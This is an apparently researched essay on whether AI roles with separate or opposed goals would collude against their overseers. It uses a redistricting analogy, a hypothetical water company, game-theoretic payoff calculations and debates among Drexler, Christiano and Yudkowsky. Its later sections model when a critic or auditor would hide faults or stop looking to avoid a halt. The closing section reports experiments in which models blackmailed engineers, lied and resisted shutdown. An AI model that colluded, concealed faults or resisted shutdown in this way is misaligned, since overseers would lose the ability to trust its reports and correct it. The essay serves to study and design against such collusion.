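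PPIC counts a seat as competitive if voter registration falls between a five-point Republican lead and a ten-point Democratic one, because Democrats cross party lines more often than Republicans do. *California's 2011 Redistricting*, from PPIC, reports that the commission's final map raised the number of competitive seats by this measure from 4 to 10 in California's US House delegation, from 9 to 11 in the state Assembly and from 3 to 7 in the state Senate.

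That is 28 competitive seats out of 173, up from 16. This is a large proportional increase, but about five in six seats were still uncompetitive, even though the people who drew the new lines had no seats to protect. Incumbents in the 2000s were therefore probably safe mostly because of where Californians lived and how they voted. The 2001 deal removed much of the competition that would have remained.

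In 2012, California's new district lines forced two sitting Democratic congressmen, Brad Sherman and Howard Berman, to run against each other. Berman, whose brother Michael had drawn the 2001 districts, lost. WGBH's *Political Battles Still Dog Redistricting in California* (2013) explains that Sherman won largely because the new district contained many of his old voters. Democrats gained four House seats, and some Republicans complained that the process was corrupt.

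Districts drawn by legislatures were also the least competitive in other states. Pildes reports that in 2002 the winner took less than 60 percent of the two-party vote in 31 percent of congressional districts drawn by commissions, 23 percent of those drawn by courts and 16 percent of those drawn by legislatures. The order was the same in 1992. States that choose commissions may differ from other states in ways that also affect competition, so these gaps are weaker evidence than a change within one state.

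### How the truce broke down

The law professor Heather Gerken wrote in an article archived by FairVote that the parties used to fight over districts once a decade and then leave them alone for ten years. Texas Republicans broke this long-standing custom in 2003, when they redrew the state's map after winning control of its House. Few other states did the same until 2025.

In the summer of 2025, Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw their congressional districts before the 2026 elections. Texas went first, with a map meant to gain Republicans five seats. California's Democrats responded with a map meant to gain their party five, and in November voters approved it in place of the commission's map. Persily's doubt about whether nonpartisan redistricting could last now seems more justified, although the California measure returns redistricting to the commission after the 2030 census.

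By June 2026, eight states had enacted maps from which Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026). Democrats hoped to gain up to six from California and from Utah, where a judge had imposed a new map. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois turned down their own parties' requests to redraw maps. In Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland, new maps passed the lower houses but failed in the state senates, even though the party that stood to gain controlled each senate.

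The new maps had the same weakness as the partisan map in the table. Trump would have won more than 54 percent of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts that Republicans had redrawn to win (Associated Press, *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*, 2026). That share is enough to win in most years, but it wasn't in 2026, when voters had turned against him. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats. *Texas GOP's gerrymander could backfire in U.S. House races* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) cites early returns that had Republicans taking at most one of the five Texas seats they wanted and losing two they already held. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Republicans lost all nine of the redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or better for Democrats, though those nine already looked vulnerable.

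Still, the maps seem to have helped the party as a whole. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 districts. But the new maps hurt particular members. Monica De La Cruz, a Republican congresswoman from Texas, got a district with the same share of Trump voters as before, but about three in five of its adults were new to her, and she lost. Mapmakers drawing a bipartisan map would have had no reason to move those adults into her district.

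### When the pact held

The 2001 deal depended on incumbents having a say over the district lines. It ended when California's voters used ballot measures, which let them change the rules without the legislature's consent. In a state without ballot measures, voters would have had to ask the politicians who benefited from the deal to undo it. The water company's engineers are in a better position than those voters because they write the rules themselves, but they would lose that advantage if they started leaving the rules to the AI roles.

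This kind of cooperation also requires enough seats for everyone. Some states lost seats in Congress after the 2000 census, so no map could have saved all the incumbents there, and four who had to run against other incumbents were defeated. The water company's four roles have no such conflict, because keeping the system running keeps all of them running.

Each side must also expect to need the other's restraint later. Katz and Mair noticed that the British parties were becoming less like a cartel in the early 1990s, after Labour had lost four elections in a row. Labour became more open to a voting system that would break the two-party hold on power, and the Conservatives shared fewer public appointments with Labour. When one party expects to lose every time, it has little reason to protect the arrangement, and a rival confident of winning has little reason to share.

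Finally, the pact holds only while incumbents care more about their own safety than their party's total. In 2025, the pressure came from a president who wanted a majority and had no House seat of his own to lose. This is a likelier explanation for the change than the narrow Republican majority, which made every seat valuable. The House was about as evenly divided in 2001, with 221 Republicans and 212 Democrats, yet California's Democrats passed up the chance of more seats.

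Politicians may be able to keep such a pact without negotiating with their opponents. Yablon (2022) reviewed redistricting in all fifty states and found that mapmakers often protect themselves by keeping the old districts as far as they can and placing one incumbent in each. This is much less conspicuous than drawing a strangely shaped district.

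## Can AI roles with opposed goals still share an interest in avoiding shutdown?

Suppose the water company changes how it scores two of its AI roles. For each maintenance task, the proposer drafts a plan and the critic argues against it. The proposer gets one point if the engineers adopt the plan, and the critic gets the point if they accept its objection, so each role can gain only at the other's expense.

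There are 20 tasks left this year, and each role expects to win about half of them, so each expects 10 more points. Although the roles disagree about every plan, both would lose those 10 points if the engineers halted the system today.

Game theorists call a contest *constant-sum* when the players' gains add up to the same total however it ends. The players can't both gain by working together, because anything that helps one hurts the other by the same amount. The contest over the 20 tasks is constant-sum while the system runs, since splits of 12 to 8 and 3 to 17 both add up to 20. It stops being constant-sum once a halt is possible, because a halt would reduce the total to 0.

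Two rival roles can both gain from making a halt less likely. If each would earn 10 points without a halt, a 30 percent chance of one before the next task lowers each role's expected score to 7. If together they can cut that chance to 10 percent, each role's expected score rises to 9, though neither wins a larger share of the tasks. Even a weak critic likely to win only 2 of the 20 tasks would lose those 2 in a halt.

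The result depends on what each role counts as success. Suppose the engineers instead score each role by its *lead*, meaning its own points minus its rival's.

| What happens | Points (proposer, critic) | Total points | Leads (proposer, critic) | Total of the leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system runs and the proposer does better | 15, 5 | 20 | 10, −10 | 0 |
| The system runs and they tie | 10, 10 | 20 | 0, 0 | 0 |
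| The engineers halt the system today | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The leads add up to 0 in every row, so this contest stays constant-sum even when a halt is possible. A role that expects to tie doesn't care whether the system keeps running, and one that expects to fall behind prefers a halt. Opposed goals therefore rule out a shared interest in survival only if they are also opposed over the halt.

### Drexler's six conditions

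Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that designers can make collusion fragile even among systems far more capable than people. He lists six conditions that favour collusion, pairs each with its opposite, and thinks engineers have ordinary reasons unrelated to collusion to choose the opposites.

| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the second |
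|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several competing systems produce better answers |
| Collusion works even if some refuse to join | One defector ruins it | Any of several critics can catch a bad answer |
| Similar actors, with shared histories and objectives | Different histories and conflicting objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Fewer connections create fewer unwanted dependencies |
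| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others mostly can't observe | A fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives stable results |
| Common knowledge of all this | Roles don't know the circumstances that matter | Each system needs training only on what its task requires |

Most of these conditions are familiar from human conspiracies. A larger conspiracy has more people who might talk. Members who meet repeatedly can punish a traitor next time, if they know who betrayed them. *Common knowledge* means everyone knows the situation, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without it, a member who wants to join in can't be sure anyone else will.

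Drexler claims only that some arrangements of highly capable AI systems would not collude. He was replying to the many people who had told him that such systems inevitably would, so describing one arrangement that would collude doesn't refute him. But as one reader pointed out to him, an engineer choosing a design also needs to know how likely collusion is in that design.

The same reader worried that copies of one model might have no reason to betray each other. This matters because large models could fill any or all of the roles, as Drexler acknowledges in *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler agreed that designers may sometimes have to treat several copies as a single source of information, but he added that some barriers work even between copies. If they can't exchange new information, they can't base a joint plan on it, and without a shared clock they can't easily act at the same moment.

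His claim about ordinary engineering has held up less well. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) points out that developers now train agents to work together on coding projects too large for any one of them. This training rewards similar agents for coordinating closely over many steps, ideally with little communication. The essay argues that wanted and unwanted coordination are so alike that teaching only the wanted kind will be hard. A company can still build its audit from isolated and dissimilar systems, but it may have to forgo the convenience of agents trained to work together.

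### Two agents and a cookie

In *On heterogeneous objectives*, Paul Christiano (2015) explores how much a designer can achieve by removing these conditions one at a time. In his example, two agents each get a daily chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent earns 1. It looks as if no cookie will ever be stolen, because each agent does better by stopping the other.

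But if both steal, each earns 1 point a day when neither steps in and loses 1 when both do. Agents that can make binding promises will therefore agree to leave each other alone. If the designer prevents such promises, repeated interaction can have the same effect, since an agent that steps in today can expect the other to step in tomorrow.

Agents that meet only once might still cooperate if they can communicate or read each other's reasoning. If they can't, two agents that think alike might each work out what the other will do, or one might simulate the other. Christiano doesn't know whether there are other ways to cooperate, and a designer who relied on blocking every way wouldn't know either.

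He still doubts that collusion is inevitable, because he thinks it depends on how developers train the agents. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a model slightly so that it would have done better on the example it has just seen. It takes that example as given, even if the model's own behaviour influenced which example came up. Under idealised assumptions, the model will on average do almost as well as any fixed alternative would have done on the same examples.

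An agent trained in this way would stop the theft because it would score higher that day than if it let the theft happen. The other agent may retaliate the next day, but that would not affect the choice. Similarly, an auditor trained only to judge one night's records at a time should report the forty false inspections, since its training gives it no credit for the additional nights it would gain by staying silent.

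This is a good argument about what training rewards, but it has two important gaps. The mathematical guarantee assumes that small improvements reliably lead to the best available model, which isn't true of large neural networks. Training might also produce a model that pursues long-term goals of its own, although nobody scored it on them. Christiano acknowledges both problems. He broadly agrees that designers shouldn't combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals and count on them to stay in conflict.

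He also considers giving two learners nearly opposite goals by training them on a game that one wins and the other loses. Even then, he notes, both might do well by changing the setup of the game. The proposer and the critic would be doing this if they made a halt less likely.

### Yudkowsky's reply

When Drexler posted his argument online in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied. He asked readers to imagine twenty systems much smarter than the people in charge of them. If all twenty would do better by cooperating, he thought it was hubris to expect people to get them to betray one another. He argued that each system could estimate how the others would behave and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People would be left out because they couldn't predict the systems well enough to make a reliable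 deal with them.

Drexler answered that vague claims about smart entities didn't justify dismissing a promising approach, and that doing so would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that some possible group of twenty superintelligences contains a traitor, but said the important question is which systems present training methods can produce. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler suggested using them to design and test defences before the stronger ones arrive.

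By this point they were partly discussing different problems. Yudkowsky wanted a plan that would still work once superintelligence arrived, whereas the water company only needs an auditor that reports false valve records. His concession about weaker systems may therefore be enough for the company. But the AI roles there wouldn't need to be very clever to collude, since each would only have to keep quiet.

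Yudkowsky also objected that AIs checking one another for deception have to think about other minds and how to deceive them. He would rather build an AI that never thinks about such things. How much this matters depends on the job. Comparing valve records with sensor data takes little understanding of deception, but catching a capable executor that is trying to hide something may take a great deal.

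He allowed one exception to his main argument. If two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one of them might have a reason to betray the other. He didn't think this would help much, because nobody can set the goals of a trained neural network that precisely.

### Are unrelated goals opposed goals?

Another participant thought the exception covered far more cases. Two AIs with unrelated long-term goals would each want to remake the universe in its own way, so any gain for one would be a loss for the other. They might ally, but only until one could overpower the other.

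A commenter called TekhneMakre, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, objected that this was not a constant-sum game, because people might switch off both AIs and that outcome has a payoff too. The table shows the payoffs the two sides discussed, listing the first AI's payoff first.

| Outcome | Exactly opposite goals | Unrelated goals |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI controls the universe | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
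| The second AI controls the universe | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither does, because people switch off both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a simple example, two AIs can prevent their shutdown by working together, and then they toss a coin for control. If their goals are exactly opposite, the coin toss is worth 0 to each of them (half of 1 plus half of −1). Being switched off is also worth 0, so they have no reason to cooperate. If their goals are unrelated, the coin toss is worth 0.5 (half of 1 plus half of 0) and being switched off is still worth 0, so each AI would prefer even a one-in-a-thousand chance of control to certain shutdown.

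The payoffs for unrelated goals add up to 1, 1 and 0, so the game isn't constant-sum. They correspond to the scoring by points from the start of the section, on a larger scale, and the column for opposite goals corresponds to the scoring by leads.

The other participant accepted the arithmetic but thought it left out too much. They argued that someone always ends up in control, so an outcome in which nobody wins is very unlikely. People would then be a third contender, and an AI might just as well side with them against the other AI. TekhneMakre replied that the discussion had been about AIs that people might switch off, and was right about that case. If a shutdown is possible and would leave both AIs with nothing, both gain by preventing it, even if they would fight each other afterwards.

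The point about people as a third contender is still useful, because the overseer can make a better offer, so a shared interest doesn't determine what anyone will do. At the water company, the critic would lose 10 points by helping the engineers, a modest amount for them to outbid.

The participants also disagreed about whether designers could make one AI the enemy of another by reversing its goals. A formula is easy to reverse, but the proposer and the critic already have exactly opposite scores on every task, and both still lose from a halt. A designer would also have to reverse the value of the halt, and training might still not give the models the goals that the formula describes.

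### Two players or many

In a comment under his proposal *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad finds Drexler's arguments convincing but thinks they depend on careful design and large ensembles of systems. In a two-player game without such constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more capable.

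As an example of a two-player game, davidad gives debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue against each other and a person judges who won. Whatever one side gains from the judge's decision, the other loses, much as the proposer and the critic do when the engineers decide. By his reasoning, the proposer and the critic would be the water company's most worrying combination, although their rivalry is the most visible part of the design.

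davidad also describes a way to limit what collusion could achieve. Some programs check a plan by searching through a huge number of cases, and an AI can speed them up by guessing where to look first. A bad guess makes the program slower but can't change its answer. An AI in that job could join a conspiracy and still have very little to offer it.

An Alignment Forum post, *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, is more pessimistic about playing AIs off against each other. It reviews exotic ways superintelligent systems might cooperate, such as predicting each other's decisions or inspecting each other's code, but argues that they wouldn't need these methods. Powerful parties talk to each other more often and understand each other better than they understand weaker parties, so they get more chances to bargain, and the weaker side's offers lose to theirs.

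The post illustrates this with a small tribe that tries to set two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet constantly and soon see what it is doing. They use the tribe's offers as bargaining chips with each other and eventually make a deal at its expense.

One commenter replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that some Native American peoples did much better than others, probably in part because of the allies they chose. The author asked how often colonised peoples came out ahead by playing the powers against each other, and the commenter didn't claim that they usually did. Colonial powers, though, competed for territory that only one of them could hold, which is close to a constant-sum game, and the peoples they colonised could seldom remove them all at once. An overseer with an off switch can shut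 down every AI role at once, which gives the roles a stronger reason to unite than the colonial powers had.

The same commenter expected AIs that partly share human values to form one coalition and the others to form a rival one. This would help the engineers if one of their four roles cared enough about honest reporting to accept a halt. It would help much less if all four came from the same model, because they would probably have the same flaws.

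A different commenter thought the whole picture was unrealistic because most software answers a request and keeps no memory of it. Such an AI might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the structure of a building. It would have no information about who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and no memory of earlier dealings. This is the best of the objections for separated roles, because it removes the frequent contact that the post relies on and may also remove any reason to care whether the system is still running tomorrow. But the water company's auditor has to compare this month's records with last month's, and without any memory it would miss faults that develop slowly.

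### What a shared interest does to the six conditions

Yudkowsky's argument requires agents that care about what happens after the present task, all do better by cooperating, and are capable enough to trust each other without a contract. Drexler's argument requires designers who keep the systems diverse and poorly informed about one another, and give them narrow tasks. A shared interest in survival meets some of Yudkowsky's conditions and makes the others less important, because roles that would all lose from a shutdown have little reason to betray each other.

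In the cookie game, each agent is tempted to step in, so the pair need promises or the threat of retaliation to hold back. Now suppose that a report from either the auditor or the critic would certainly lead to a halt, and would earn the role that made it less than that role expects from the months ahead. Each then does better by staying silent as long as the other does. If either expected the other to report, it would lose nothing by reporting too, because the halt would come anyway. But neither is tempted to report first, so they don't need promises or threats to stay silent.

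Limiting communication does little here because tacit collusion needs no messages. It doesn't need common knowledge either. The auditor has to know the company's rule and its own score, and to think that no other role is about to report. Hiding the rule from the auditor would prevent collusion better than hiding the critic from it.

Making the roles forget past decisions removes the threat of retaliation, but they no longer need that threat to collude. They still have a stake in avoiding shutdown, because an auditor that remembers nothing about last week can still aim for a high total score over the year. Limiting a role to single decisions helps only if its measure of success also ends with each decision. Giving the roles conflicting objectives doesn't solve the problem either, as the 20 tasks show.

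Markets provide some evidence that rivals can collude without communicating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent, although the algorithms had no channel for explicit communication. But these algorithms were not language models, and they could observe each other's prices and respond day after day, which fully met Drexler's fifth condition.

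Language models can coordinate without that history. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players choose separately and succeed by making the same choice. The models often did as well as people or better, though they struggled when the obvious answer depended on culture. In one game, two players each decided who should get every disk on a board, and both were penalized wherever they disagreed. Each player gained from getting disks, so the game combined rivalry with a shared interest in agreeing. Playing against students' recorded choices, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple rule that gave each disk to the nearest player.

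Models from the same family coordinated substantially better with each other, which supports Drexler's advice to use dissimilar ones. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes made coordination worse. GPT-oss-120B would write a long justification and then pick the first option on a shuffled list. This counts somewhat against the idea that better reasoners will always cooperate, at least for present models. But these games were hard because several answers were equally good and the players had to guess the same one. Roles that all lose from a halt don't have this problem, because they all do best if everyone stays silent.

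Private channels may still matter for more elaborate schemes, such as agreeing on which records to falsify. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents with a secret channel used it to coordinate against their opponents in every game where they communicated. Limiting communication is therefore still worthwhile.

Drexler's other defences, many actors and sensitivity to a single defector, hold up better. One honest report is enough to alert the engineers, even if every other role acts on its stake. Suppose each critic has a 5 percent chance of reporting a fault even though silence would score better. If the critics decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 14 percent with three critics and about 64 percent with twenty. If all twenty run from the same weights and always decide alike, the chance remains 5 percent.

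## When does a role lose more by reporting a fault than by hiding it?

Reporting a fault may earn a role a reward, but it may also cause a halt. Whether the role gains overall depends on the size of its stake and on whether another role would have reported the fault anyway. Suppose the water company's critic notices that next week's plan relies on the forty valve inspections that never took place, and must decide whether to tell the engineers.

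The calculation below uses invented numbers. It assumes the critic always picks the option with the higher expected score, which a real AI model may not do.

### The critic's choice

Five quantities enter the calculation:

- *S* is the critic's stake. It expects 10 more points from this year's remaining tasks and would lose them in a halt, so S = 10.
- *q* is the chance that a report leads to a halt. The engineers might fail to confirm the report or decide that the fault was minor, so q = 0.8.
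- *R* is the reward for reporting, 2 points.
- *P* is the penalty if the engineers find out that the critic knew and kept quiet, 5 points.
- *m* is the chance that another role reports the fault.

If the critic reports the fault, it earns R but loses S with probability q, so its expected result is R − qS, or 2 − 8 = −6.

If the critic hides the fault, nothing happens unless another role reports it. In that case, the critic incurs the penalty and faces the same risk of a halt. Its expected result is −m(P + qS), or −13m.

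The critic therefore reports when R − qS is greater than −m(P + qS). Rearranged, the condition is:

R + mP > (1 − m)qS

The left side is what the critic gains by reporting, which is the reward plus the penalty it avoids. The right side is what it loses by reporting. The factor (1 − m) is there because a halt that another role would have caused anyway is not a loss caused by the critic's report.

If nobody else would report, m is 0 and the critic compares a gain of 2 with a loss of 8, so it hides the fault. It switches to reporting once m passes about 0.46 (6 divided by 13). With m still at 0, it would also report if its stake fell below 2.5, which happens when fewer than five tasks remain in the year. A critic that could choose when to report might therefore keep quiet for months and then report the false inspections in the last few weeks of the year.

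The next table shows how far the threshold moves when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | The critic reports if m is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Double the reward | 0.31 |
| Double the penalty | 0.33 |
| Halve the stake, or halve the chance of a halt | 0.22 |
| Double the stake | 0.67 |
| Count rewards and penalties only if the system keeps running | 0.84 |

Halving the stake has the same effect as halving the chance of a halt because only their product matters. The table doesn't show that the penalty only applies if somebody else exposes the critic, so when m is 0, even an enormous penalty makes no difference.

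The last row concerns the basic calculation's assumption that the points R and P still count after a halt. If they count only while the system runs, an 80 percent chance of a halt makes each worth a fifth as much. A penalty is therefore a weak deterrent for a role that expects to be switched off before the penalty takes effect.

### Two stable outcomes

So far m has been a fixed number, but it depends on what other roles facing the same choice do. Suppose the auditor has also found the false inspections and has the same stake, reward and penalty as the critic. Assume also that no other role will report, that two reports are no more likely to cause a halt than one, that each role that reports earns the reward, and that an investigation always reveals who kept quiet. The table gives the critic's expected result first.

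| | Auditor reports | Auditor hides |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reports | −6, −6 | −6, −13 |
| Critic hides | −13, −6 | 0, 0 |

The critic does better by hiding the fault if it expects the auditor to hide it (0 against −6), and by reporting the fault if it expects the auditor to report it (−6 against −13). The same holds for the auditor, so "all hide" and "all report" are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither role gains by changing its choice alone. Both roles prefer "all hide".

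The outcome depends on what each role expects the others to do, as well as on the payoffs. A critic that knew nothing about the auditor and assumed a 50 percent chance that it would report would report too, because 50 percent is just above the threshold. More roles make silence harder to sustain. With three other roles deciding independently, the critic reports if it thinks each has at least a 19 percent chance of reporting. With nineteen others, a little over 3 percent each is enough. But if no role in a system has ever reported a serious fault, each has reason to expect the others to stay silent, and its own silence gives them reason to expect the same of it.

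Copies of one AI model are a harder case. If the critic and the auditor run from the same weights, the critic might reason that the auditor will make the same choice it does. That leaves only two possible cells of the table, and the payoff is higher when both hide the fault (0) than when both report it (−6). The critic is then no longer uncertain about the auditor's choice, which is what might lead two different models to report.

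Suppose the engineers replace the auditor with one that has no stake, reports everything it finds and catches half of all faults. Then m is at least 0.5 for the critic and every other role, even if they all hide the fault. Hiding now has an expected result of −6.5 and reporting still has −6, so "all hide" is no longer stable. Once one role reports, m rises further for the others. Reporting is also better for copies that always decide alike, since each would get −6.5 if they all hid the fault and −6 if they all reported it.

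An auditor that misses half the faults can make the other roles report, which is encouraging, but the margin is only half a point. With 23 tasks left in the year instead of 20, the critic would have a stake of 11.5 and would go back to hiding the fault. It would also hide the fault if rewards and penalties counted only while the system ran.

### When silence has to be bought

Economists who study collusion usually start with a supervisor who has nothing to lose from an honest report, so somebody has to pay for the supervisor's silence. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the classic treatment, has three parties: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal.

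In Tirole's setting, the agent knows whether conditions make the job easy or hard. When it is easy, the agent can work slowly and still collect the pay for a hard job, as long as the principal doesn't find out. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job was easy, which it can hide but can't forge. Tirole also assumed the agent and supervisor can make a secret deal and rely on each other to keep it, although no court would enforce it.

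An agent that gains from hiding a fault will offer the supervisor a share of that gain. Tirole showed that the principal can do no better than to offer contracts that make such a bribe not worth paying. This is expensive, because the supervisor's reward for producing proof has to match the most the agent would pay to suppress it. The principal therefore has a reason to reduce what the agent can gain from concealment, even if the agent then works less hard.

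In the water company example, suppose a human inspector with no stake finds the false records. If the inspector reports them, the inspector earns 2 and the executor expects to lose 8. Any bribe between 2 and 8 from the executor would leave both better off, so the engineers have to raise the inspector's reward above 8. When nobody else will report, the critic also needs a reward above 8, because the critic itself expects to lose 8 by reporting.

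This difference affects which precautions work. The company can make bribery harder by monitoring payments, reading messages, or rotating inspectors so often that nobody trusts their promises. These measures might stop the inspector's deal, but they don't change the critic's decision, because the critic can stay silent without a bribe, a message or a promise.

Roles that share a stake can still bribe each other. The proposer would also expect to lose 8, and it could bribe the critic by leaving obvious mistakes in its drafts for the critic to catch. The engineers would then have to offer more than 16 to cover both the critic's loss and the proposer's best bribe. With rewards that large, the critic would profit from serious faults and might let them happen. Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge proof rules out invented faults, but not real ones that a role could have prevented.

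### Choosing not to look

A supervisor can also agree not to look for faults, which leaves it with nothing to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's analysis by adding a cost of supervision and letting the agent pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if the cost of monitoring is low and monitoring is likely to produce information.

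With a shared stake, the critic might stop looking without being paid to. A critic that never checked the inspections hasn't concealed anything, so it avoids the penalty. If it doesn't look, its expected loss from a fault is only mqS, or 8m, from the chance that another role's report leads to a halt. If it finds and reports the fault, it loses 6, so looking is worthwhile only if m is above 0.75, a much higher threshold than 0.46.

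With the auditor that has no stake and catches half the faults, the critic's expected score is −6.5 if it hides a known fault, −6 if it reports the fault and −4 if it never looked. The auditor makes hiding worse than reporting, but not looking is still the best option. The engineers could penalise the critic for every fault it misses, but that would also punish honest mistakes. The ordinary points for minor faults give the critic some reason to look, but it can earn many of them without checking the valve records.

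### Conflict and consent

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) concludes that separating the executive from the legislature can protect voters from officials who abuse their power only if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy requires the consent of both.

Forteza and Pereyra (2017) use a simplified version in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*. The executive and the legislature can each take public money for themselves, up to a combined limit, and each likes its own takings but dislikes the other's. The executive first sets the total, and the legislature then divides it.

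Suppose the limit is 10. The legislature will keep all of whatever total the executive sets, since it gains nothing by sharing. The executive can foresee that it would get none of the money, and it would dislike seeing the legislature take it, so it sets the total at 0. The voters lose nothing, even though both officials would steal from them if they could. If the voters instead let the executive make both decisions, it would take the full 10.

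The officials could still gain by colluding. If each values a unit of its own takings at 1 and dislikes a unit of the other's at 0.5, an equal split of 10 is worth 2.5 to each (5 minus 2.5), which is better than 0. But once the executive had set the total at 10, the legislature would do better by breaking the deal and keeping everything. As in Tirole's case, collusion depends on a promise that one party has a reason to break.

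The water company already meets the requirement for consent. The false inspections stay hidden only if every role that knows about them keeps quiet, so each of those roles can veto the concealment. The missing condition is a conflict that gives a role a reason to use its veto. A legislature that betrays the executive ends up with all the money, but a critic that betrays the auditor goes from 0 to −6. The critic and the proposer do have a real conflict over maintenance plans, but it gives neither a reason to reveal the false inspections.

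Separation can even make things worse. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of their paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn of a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same funds and each ignores what its spending costs the others. They add that the rules for appointing officials must be designed to prevent collusion, which fits Madison's advice on appointments.

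Requiring consent also has a drawback, which is the main subject of Forteza and Pereyra's paper. A legislature that can block theft can also block reforms that voters want. In the paper, voters give up checks and balances when they expect to gain more from reform than they lose to theft. In 1999, for example, 72 percent of voters in a Venezuelan plebiscite approved changes that moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. Engineers may be similarly tempted to let the executor act alone if the critic and auditor keep holding up urgent repairs.

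### Dividing the regulators

Another possible remedy is to divide the job of checking. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) compare a single regulator with several who split the tasks and means of monitoring. They assume the regulators are self-interested and may offer to hide what they know about a firm in return for a bribe. They find that separation can reduce the regulators' freedom to abuse their position and make collusion cheaper to prevent.

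In a simplified example, hiding a fault is worth 8 to a firm if its other faults also stay hidden, but only 3 if they come out. A single regulator who sees all of the firm's business knows which case applies, and can sometimes demand nearly 8 for silence. A regulator who sees only part of the business doesn't know which case applies, and can't ask for more than 3 if the firm is to accept in either case. The government then needs a reward of just over 3 to outbid the firm.

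This depends on the regulator wanting a guaranteed deal. Laffont and Martimort found that their result held under several changes, but only if the regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. In the example, a regulator willing to risk a refusal might still ask for 8.

Dividing an audit reduces the bribe that each regulator can demand, but this benefit mostly disappears when the regulators have a stake of their own. The water company's roles aren't asking for bribes. If the engineers split the auditor in two and give each half the same stake, each half still expects to lose 8 by causing a halt. The split could help by raising m, but only if the added role has some chance of reporting.

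The split could also do harm if one half sees only the executor's records and the other only the sensor data, because neither can then compare the two, and the false inspections will go unnoticed.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations assume that the checkers weigh gains against losses and choose the best option. That is a simplification even for human officials, and AI models may not maximise anything so definite. A role might not know how the engineers score it, or might not act on what it knows. If its training has taught it to report every fault it finds, it will report the false inspections even when S is 10 and m is 0. Or it might protect the system even when its score gives it no reason to, perhaps because it has learned from human writing that people cover for their colleagues.

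The formula can include a habit of honesty. If hiding a fault goes against the critic's training strongly enough to count as a loss of more than 6 points, the critic will report even if nobody else would. But nobody knows how to measure such a habit in points, so including it does little to reduce the uncertainty. The calculation is more useful for finding designs in which the score conflicts with the duty to report, leaving engineers to rely on the habit alone.

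Shared blind spots are a more practical limit, because they lower m. If two auditors with no stake each catch a third of all faults and their misses are independent, m is about 0.56, which is high enough for the critic to report. If both auditors miss the same faults, m stays at 0.33 and the critic keeps quiet.

An average catch rate can also mislead the engineers, because the critic's choice depends on the chance that somebody else will report the particular fault it has found. Suppose false inspections and false invoices are equally common, and a single auditor with no stake catches 90 percent of the false inspections but only 10 percent of the false invoices. The auditor catches half of all faults, as in the earlier example, but a critic that has learned this pattern will report the false inspections and hide the false invoices.

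## Do AI models act to keep themselves and other models running?

In some experiments, AI models have lied in reports, changed settings and copied files to keep a model running, although nobody had asked them to protect it. How often this happens ranges from almost never to nearly every time, depending on the model and the details of the test.

In the calculations above, the water company's critic hides a fault only when silence raises its score. Most of the models in these experiments had no score to gain. If a model protects others without reward, the engineers can't rely on better scoring alone to get honest reports.

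### Avoiding their own shutdown

Anthropic ran the best-known tests of self-preservation in 2025. It placed models from several developers, including its own Claude models, in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal or stay in use by doing something harmful. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models in other scenarios took actions involving corporate espionage and simulated murder.

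Palisade, a research group, tested whether a model would let people switch it off before it had finished a task. In a follow-up with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4, the group used much stricter instructions, including one that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the stricter wording made resistance to shutdown less common but often didn't eliminate it. According to Turner's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade's researchers conceded that they had no robust explanation for the resistance.

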